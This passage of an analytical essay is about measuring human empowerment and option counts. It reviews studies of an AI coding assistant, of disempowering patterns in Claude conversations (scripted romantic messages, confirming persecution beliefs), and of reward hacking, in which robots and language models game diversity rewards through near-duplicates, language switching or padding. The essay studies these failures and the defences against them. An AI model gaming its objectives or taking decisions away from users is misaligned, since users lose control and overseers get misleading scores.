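| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

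The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. People accepted a higher share of the trained assistant's suggestions, but it made far fewer, so by these averages they accepted about 17 from it and 21 from the other assistant. They seem to have liked having less to read and reject.

The trained assistant's suggestions were also about half as long, so the study doesn't show that stopping at decisions caused the improvement. A simulation addressed this by including assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. With Gemma 3 playing the programmer, Llama solved more than twice as many problems when trained by the new method as when trained by the best alternative. This is good evidence that where the assistant stops matters, at least for a simulated programmer. But neither test measured how many different programs a person could still have written.

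### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Most conversations don't reveal a person's values, so they mainly rated the potential for each kind of harm, using automated tools that kept the conversations private.

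The most common kind of severe potential, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude supplied complete messages with emojis and instructions on when to send them. Some people who sent such messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In other patterns, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that they were being persecuted, or declared that someone they knew was "toxic".

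Counting options would not detect most of this. Sharma and colleagues write that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". A person who sends a scripted message could have written any other message, so they have as many options as before. Offering ten distinct scripts instead of one would raise the count of suggestions, but the person might still be handing over the decision.

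Some of the subtler measures would detect part of the problem. Effective empowerment, which depends on what a person actually does, would fall if they always sent the assistant's script, because their choice would add no information once the script was known. But it would also fall for someone who happily lets an assistant write routine emails. Heitzig and Potham's measure could register a false belief if its model of the person included that belief, since someone who wrongly thinks the pool has closed is less likely to get there when they want to swim. None of these measures would register a change in what the person values, such as when a user accepts that a friend is "toxic" and no longer wants to phone them, though they still can.

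The study also found that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of positive ratings than average. Such conversations seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. If people often approve of an assistant that takes decisions away from them, the 78% preference in the programming study is weak evidence that the programmers had more control.

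Sharma and colleagues' framework also has a limitation, because they deliberately set aside how many options a person has. They accept that a prisoner can be situationally empowered by understanding their circumstances and acting on their own values. If an assistant cancelled someone's library and pool bookings and told them so, that person could still be fully empowered in this sense, even if the café was the only place left to go.

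## Raising the count without giving the person more choice

A score that counts a person's options can rise when the person has gained nothing, whereas a score that deliberately ignores the number of options may not fall when an assistant takes away the person's bookings. These errors matter more once somebody benefits from a higher score, because anyone trying to raise it will tend to find the cases where it is most wrong.

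### Who can exploit a count?

An AI trained to raise the count will use whatever method is easiest, even if it has no intention to deceive. For example, it will book tables instead of pool lanes if tables are easier to book.

The designer can change the count before the AI does anything, by choosing what the AI's model records and how different two outcomes look in it. For example, setting the similarity between café tables below 0.25 is enough to rank five tables above three venues. A designer might do this by accident, or because the system then scores better in tests.

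A company selling an assistant can report a higher score without changing the AI or its representation, by choosing which measure to publish. If one measure of variety rose between two versions and another fell, the company could truthfully advertise the one that rose.

### Four routes to a higher score

The easiest way to raise the count is to add near-duplicates. Suppose an assistant reserves a table at the same restaurant for every minute from 7:00 to 7:59. The person has 60 options, or 5.9 bits, although hardly anyone cares whether dinner starts at 7:00 or 7:01. Three different restaurants at 7:00 would give them only 1.6 bits.

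An AI can also raise the count by adding controls whose settings change nothing important, like the cabinet of switches in the side-effect example. A panel of ten on-off coloured lights on a café table has 1,024 settings, so it counts for 10 bits, far more than adding the library and the pool.

Weighting by similarity helps less here than it does with tables, because each added control multiplies the score. Suppose two situations that differ in one light have a similarity of 0.9, and each further light that differs multiplies the similarity by 0.9. Each light then multiplies the maximum diversity by $2/1.9$, or about 1.05. With 18 lights, a single café table scores 2.52, just above the 2.5 of the three venues.

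A representation can also exaggerate differences that are easy to produce. Suppose a household assistant measures how different two situations are by how many pixels change in its camera image. Opening the curtains changes most of the image, while unlocking the front door changes almost none of it. The assistant would therefore give the person many ways to arrange the curtains before it unlocked the door so they could leave.

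The last way to raise the count is to remove options that the representation does not record. Suppose the representation includes bookings but not whether a friend can come. Moving the pool booking to a cheaper hour, when the friend is at work, frees enough money to book another café table. The count rises from 3 to 4, but the person can no longer swim with their friend.

These examples are invented, but researchers have seen similar behaviour in simulated robots and language models. Neither line of work measured a person's options, so the results are evidence about what optimisers do with objectives of this kind, and only indirect evidence about assistants.

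### Skills that barely differ

In unsupervised skill discovery, a simulated robot learns a range of behaviours without any task. Before each attempt, the training program draws a random label $Z$, and the robot learns to behave differently for each label. The usual objective is the mutual information between the label and the states $S$ that the robot visits:

$$I(S;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid S)$$

Empowerment is the same quantity with the person's actions in place of the label, maximised over how the person chooses them. With labels, $H(Z)$ is constant because the program always draws them the same way, so the robot can raise the objective only by reducing $H(Z\mid S)$, the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the state. When every state reveals its label, that uncertainty is zero and the objective is at its maximum.

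Tiny differences between outcomes are enough to raise the count. With two equally likely labels, a robot that moves one centimetre left for one label and one centimetre right for the other scores one bit of mutual information between label and state. It would score the same by walking to opposite ends of a hall. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation of the states, so multiplying every distance by a thousand doesn't change it. In practice, a neural network guesses the label from the state. Rho, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Guided Skill Discovery* that such networks easily pick up minor numerical differences, so the skills a robot learns often differ only in these.

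Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019) show in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* that a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information can't exceed the logarithm of the number of samples. With 1,024 samples the limit is 10 bits, and the panel of lights could supply all 10. An AI relying on such a bound would then measure no gain from finding more important differences.

### Adding a distance

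Ozair and colleagues proposed replacing mutual information with a quantity that depends on how far apart the states are:

$$I_{\mathcal W}(S;Z)=\mathcal W\big(p(s,z),\,p(s)p(z)\big)$$

Here $p(s,z)$ is how often states and labels occur together, and $p(s)p(z)$ is how often they would if they were independent. The Wasserstein distance $\mathcal W$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

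In the example with two labels, each label always goes with its own end position. To make positions and labels unrelated, we move half of each label's probability to the other position. If we keep the labels fixed, the work is half the distance between the two positions. That is 1 centimetre for the robot that barely moves, and 5 metres for one that walks to opposite ends of a ten-metre hall.

Someone has to choose the distance used in the new measure. Ozair and colleagues used straight-line distance in their experiments on learning to represent images, and described the choice as encoding prior beliefs about the task.

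*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* reports that an earlier method, which maximised straight-line distance, learned to wave a simulated robot arm in many directions and ignored the object in front of it. Moving the arm ten centimetres counted as much as moving the object ten centimetres and was far easier, so the method could score well without moving the object.

Park, Lee and colleagues therefore defined the distance between states $s$ and $s'$ as $-\log p(s'\mid s)$, where $p(s'\mid s)$ is the estimated probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. This distance is larger for changes the robot rarely achieves with its current skills. Once the robot can easily move its arm, doing so earns little reward, and pushing the object becomes more worthwhile. The robot learned to move the object in various directions without anyone telling it that the object mattered.

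This works for a robot that needs practice, but difficulty is a poor guide to what matters to a person. An assistant using the same distance measure might work hard to get someone a table at a restaurant that is nearly always full, but treat access to an ordinary pool as a trivial change.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, chose the least number of time steps needed to get from one state to another. This doesn't depend on whether the AI describes states with coordinates or camera images. METRA learns a map $\phi$ that gives every state a position in a small space, and treats each label $z$ as a direction in that space. The robot's reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

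$$(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z\qquad\text{with}\quad\|\phi(s')-\phi(s)\|\le 1$$

The constraint lets one time step cover at most one unit on the map, so the map can't exaggerate small changes. A robot that twitches back and forth loses on one step what it gained on the step before, so it has to travel to get much reward. METRA was the first such method to discover varied ways of moving around for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots whose only input was images.

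The map has limited room, and Park, Rybkin and Levine say the distance determines which behaviours the robot learns first. If distance is measured by travel time, a café and a faraway pool count as different options, and two tables in the same café count as nearly identical. But a pool next door to the café counts as almost the same option as the café, while an identical café across town counts as very different.

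Rho and colleagues tried to measure meaning directly. A language model writes a description of each state, another model turns the descriptions into embeddings, and the distance between two states is one minus the similarity of their embeddings. The person running the system writes a prompt telling the language model what to describe. In one demonstration with four objects on a table, the robot learned to move only the edible ones, a banana and a can of meat. In another, the language model described how far the arm was from the object until the arm reached it, and then how far the object had moved. The robot learned to approach the object and push it as far as it could.

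Robot arms trained this way learned more varied skills than arms trained with five other methods. But the prompt now replaces the similarity matrix, so it determines whether five café tables count as nearly the same or quite different. Other people can read and criticise a prompt more easily than a learned map, but a prompt is also very easy to change.

### Was mutual information really the problem?

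Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argued in *Can a MISL Fly?* that METRA's success didn't require abandoning mutual information. They showed that METRA's method for learning the map closely approximates maximising a lower bound on mutual information. They then built a simpler mutual-information method, contrastive successor features, which performed about as well as METRA on most of their tests.

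Their reply doesn't show that plain mutual information is enough. The bound contains a term that offsets the reward for large moves on the learned map, and both METRA and the new method leave this term out of the robot's reward. When Zheng and colleagues put it back, their method failed to discover skills. The method also performed very badly when they replaced the product of map movement and label with other formulas. So a method can do without an explicit Wasserstein distance, but its reward still has to favour moving far over being barely distinguishable.

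Distance-based methods can also produce many near-duplicate skills. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, point out that a robot on open ground may learn to walk north and then learn separately to walk east, although one skill is a rotation of the other. They build this symmetry into the objective, so a skill learned in one direction carries over to the rest. They prove that this doesn't exclude any better solution if the environment is symmetric. In their tests, robots covered more ground and learned later tasks faster.

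To count a person's options, the designer would have to declare in advance which changes make no difference. Even a bathroom and its mirror image are different options for someone who can hold a grab rail only with their left hand.

### Rewarding language models for variety

More recent evidence comes from language models, which researchers now reward for giving varied answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a reward for different wording with a reward for different meaning. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers and a classifier sorted them by meaning. Each answer's diversity score was the share of the other answers that meant something else, and its reward was this score multiplied by a quality score. The reward for different wording replaced the diversity score with the share of the answer's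 four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers.

The table shows how many distinct answers the models gave on NoveltyBench, the test of variety described earlier, and how varied their four-word sequences were.

| Model | Reward | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Before this training | 5.28 | 93.9% |
| | Quality only | 2.08 | 92.8% |
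| | Quality and wording | 3.59 | 95.6% |
| | Quality and meaning | 5.49 | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | Before this training | 2.95 | 91.7% |
| | Quality only | 2.31 | 94.6% |
| | Quality and meaning | 4.26 | 95.3% |

Training the larger model for quality alone reduced the number of distinct answers it gave by about a fifth while making its wording more varied. In the smaller model, the same training removed more than half of the distinct answers and hardly changed how varied the wording was. A company that measured only word sequences could report these losses as stability or even progress.

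The comparison favours the reward for meaning, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human judgements as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier. But this overlap doesn't fully explain the reward's advantage, since it also produced better results in separate tests of quality. With this reward, the smaller model's answers beat a reference model's in 55% of one judge's comparisons, compared with 49% after training for quality alone.

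Even a classifier of meaning can count differences that don't matter to the user. In one example, a user asks which shop to check first for a leather wallet, and wants a single suggestion without reasons. Before training, the larger model answered "Amazon" four times. After training for quality and meaning, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long justification. Li and colleagues describe the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, but the user had asked for no reasons, and the four answers name only three shops.

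The reward for wording did more obvious damage in mathematics. The model often earned it by switching to another language or by adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its accuracy on a single attempt averaged 22.5% over four competitions, compared with 23.4% after training on correctness alone and 26.9% with the reward for meaning.

Post-training methods that use embeddings have had a similar problem. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on school arithmetic learned to add random text after the correct answer, which made its responses more varied. The researchers multiplied the diversity reward by the similarity between the response and the question so that irrelevant text would earn less, but the model switched to padding that was superficially related to the question. The problem didn't occur when a reward model judged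 the quality of the whole response, in place of a check on only the final answer.

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) limits this kind of exploitation by capping the diversity reward and granting it only for correct solutions. Requiring correctness wouldn't have stopped the arithmetic model, which answered correctly, but a cap would have limited its gain from padding. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only when a response meets a quality standard that depends on the prompt. It also penalizes excessive length, the wrong language and formatting errors. It measures a response's diversity by the distance to the closest other response, so a copy scores zero however far it is from the rest.

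Such penalties work best against tricks researchers have already seen. Ozair and colleagues list similar fixes from image learning, where models meant to learn what objects look like had relied on clues such as colour fringes from the camera lens. Finding and fixing each trick takes expert knowledge, and they warn that other tricks can remain.

Rewarding differences in meaning can also increase variety of meaning without a matching increase in vocabulary. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), several language models talked to each other at length. The researchers rewarded responses that differed in meaning from recent ones, from the start of the conversation and from what the other models were saying. Variety of meaning rose substantially, but the range of vocabulary levelled off early, whereas it kept growing without the reward. It isn't clear that a reader would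 have found the result more varied. A company could also choose whichever measure supported its claim.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats variety as the rational response to not knowing what a person wants, and gives no reward for diversity itself. It replaces the single reward with a distribution over possible rewards and scores a set of answers together. If a person might want coffee, books or a swim, and a list is scored only by its best suggestion for whichever they want, a sixth café adds nothing to the score. But as with the broad prior discussed earlier, the designer has to supply the distribution, and can bring the problem back by listing every café table as a separate wish.

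### What the defences cover

Defences against exploitation block different routes, and several have not been tested. The table below compares the main defences for an assistant that counts a person's options.

| Defence | What it limits | What it leaves open | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone-robust weights | Near-duplicates taking weight from other options | Badly chosen distances, unrecorded losses | Proofs, but no test with an assistant |
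| Clone-robust preference learning | Near-duplicates in comparison data | Badly chosen distances, unrecorded losses | Proofs and one simulated case |
| Fixing the representation first | Changes that make the score easier to raise | Flaws already in the representation | Inference |
| Lowest count over several representations | Gains that appear in only some of them | Losses in representations with higher counts | Inference |
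| Capping or softening maximisation | The pull of further gains | Large false gains, wrong rankings below the cap | Caps tested in language models, otherwise inference |

### Sharing weight among near-duplicates

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) introduces the problem with a scene adapted from *The Matrix*. Morpheus offers Neo a blue pill, which returns him to his old life, and a red pill, which shows him the truth. He then adds an indigo pill that also comes with $100, a navy pill that also changes Neo's hair colour, and further pills in bordeaux, cyan and green. If all seven have equal weight, blue, indigo and navy together have three sevenths of the total and green has one seventh, just because Morpheus offered more shades of blue. It seems better for similar pills to share their weight, but cyan lies between blue and green, so it has no obvious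 group to share with.

Their main application is combining many tests of an AI into one score, where several similar tests could otherwise dominate. They ask for weights that add up to one and satisfy these axioms:

1. Positivity: every item has some weight.
2. Symmetry: items that play the same role in the pattern of distances have equal weight.
3. Clone fairness: items that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
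4. Continuity: moving the items slightly changes each weight only slightly.
5. Locality: adding a near-duplicate barely changes the weights of items farther away than a chosen distance.

A stronger axiom, class continuity, was rejected. It requires that when a cluster of near-duplicates replaces one item, the cluster has nearly the same total weight as that item did. Class continuity conflicts with fairness when combined with symmetry, though it seems to be exactly what an assistant needs.

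Suppose the options are the pool and one café table. By symmetry, each has a weight of 1/2. If two very similar tables replace the one table, class continuity and symmetry give each about 1/4. If two even more similar tables then replace one of those, the three tables have weights of about 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. But if the three tables were equally far from each other and from the pool, symmetry would give each about 1/6. In both arrangements, the three tables can be as close together as we like, so tables that hardly differ can have very different weights, which violates clone fairness.

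Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and settle for locality. Their method surrounds each item with a ball of radius $r$. Each point covered by at least one ball contributes one unit, divided equally among the items whose balls cover it. An item's weight is its share of the total.

Suppose five café tables are 0.1 apart on a line, the pool is far away, and $r=1$. Each option's ball is then an interval of length 2. The tables' intervals overlap, so together they cover only 2.4, while the pool's covers 2. The pool gets $2/4.4$, or 45%, of the weight, compared with 17% if all six options had equal weights.

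These weights could repair one of the side-effect penalties. A reachability penalty that gives credit for similar states was still five times as large for closing a café with five tables as for closing the pool. With these weights, it would be 1.2 times as large. This is an inference from the formulas, and nobody seems to have tried the weighted penalty with an assistant.

The protection depends on the distances and the radius. With $r=0.05$ the intervals no longer overlap, and every option has equal weight again. Small differences can also add up. A row of 21 tables, each 0.1 from the next, covers a length of 4 and reduces the pool's share to a third. Berriaud and Wattenhofer assume the user of their method supplies a suitable distance. Their construction satisfies all the axioms only for Euclidean distances. Exact calculation is probably impractical for large sets, but random sampling gives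 good approximations.

The weights always add up to one, so their total also doesn't show how many options there are. They are suited to averages, but counting the options still requires the similarities between them.

### Near-duplicates in what people say they prefer

Near-duplicates can also distort what an AI learns from people. Language-model developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Adding near-duplicates changes these averages even if nobody's preferences change.

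For example, suppose people prefer the pool to the library 60% of the time, the pool to the café 60% of the time, and the library to the café 75% of the time. The pool wins 60% of its comparisons on average, and the library wins 57.5%. If a second, nearly identical café is added, the pool still averages 60%, but the library rises to 63.3% and takes first place because its 75% win rate against cafés now counts twice. A designer or company could therefore choose the winner by adding similar options, without changing anyone's answers.

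Procaccia and colleagues correct this by weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. They prove that adding a near-duplicate then changes the learned rewards only slightly, provided every pair of answers has been compared enough times. In a small test, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played the part of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard method, adding near-duplicates shifted the highest average reward from descriptions about romance to those about art. With the weighted method, the rewards stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can happen, but not how common it is in real training data.

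Adding a near-duplicate of an answer can shift most of the original's weight to the duplicate. Procaccia and colleagues place three answers at corners of a square, and the one at $(1,1)$ has a weight of 0.375. After they add a near-duplicate at $(0.9,1)$, the original has a weight of 0.025 and the new one 0.395, about 16 times as much. Berriaud and Wattenhofer criticise this unequal treatment. It does little harm in preference learning, because people judge the two answers almost identically and their combined weight barely changes. But if an assistant used the same weights to decide which bookings to protect, someone could remove nearly all of a particular table's protection by adding a slightly different table.

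### Restricting the representation

In several skill-discovery methods, the AI learns its representation of states while it learns to score well under that representation. A designer could instead fix the representation before optimisation begins, so that the AI can't change the measure to suit what it can already do. A company could also publish its representation and scoring rule before testing a new version, which would make it harder to pick a flattering score afterwards.

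Keeping the representation fixed would protect only against changes to the measure. The count of four-word sequences was a fixed formula, and the language model still exploited it. A fixed representation would also continue to omit details that become important later, such as a table near the door after the person breaks a leg. I have marked this defence as inference because the studies above didn't test it separately.

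One can also count options under several representations and use the lowest count. The table shows this for three ways of arranging the afternoon.

| Arrangement | Every recorded detail | Activities only | Lowest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five café tables | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One café table with ten lights | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| Café, library and pool | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the score is the lowest count across all representations, the assistant would choose the three venues, and adding tables or lights to a café would not raise its score. An AI would have to exploit every representation at once to inflate the score. But the score depends only on the representation with the lowest count. If a wheelchair user loses the only accessible table of the café's five, the count of activities stays at 1, and so does the score. Adding a representation that records accessibility helps only if its count falls below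 1.

A stricter rule would forbid any action that lowers any of the counts. That would protect the accessible table, but it would also stop the assistant from giving up a trivial detail that had its own representation. Whoever chooses the list of representations has a lot of power under both rules. Under the lowest-count rule, for instance, a designer could make every arrangement score 1 by including a representation that treats all outcomes as the same.

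### Maximising less

If some errors in the measure are unavoidable, a designer can limit how hard the AI pursues it by capping the count, so that options above the cap earn no credit. The AI then has no reason to keep adding tables forever, but the cap can't correct a wrong ranking below it. With a cap of three options, five café tables tie with the three venues, and the assistant books whichever is cheaper.

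Heitzig and Potham suggest choosing actions at random, with better-scoring actions more likely:

$$\pi(a)\propto 2^{\beta Q(a)}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-term human power, in bits, that the AI expects after action $a$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it prefers higher scores. They recommend this partly because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, which full maximisation could drive to undesirable levels.

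How much this helps depends on the size of the error. For a single decision about one person, with $\beta=1$ and the measure's other settings chosen so that $Q$ is the logarithm of the number of attainable goals, the odds between two actions equal the ratio of their counts. An assistant deciding whether to add a sixth table to the existing five would be only 1.2 times as likely to add it as to leave things unchanged. But if every setting of the lights counts as a goal, it would choose the panel over the three venues at odds of 341 to 1.

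Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces those odds to about 1.8 to 1, so the assistant would still choose the panel 64% of the time. It would also become nearly indifferent to real improvements. Given the café and the library, it would add the pool only 51% of the time, even if doing so had no downside.
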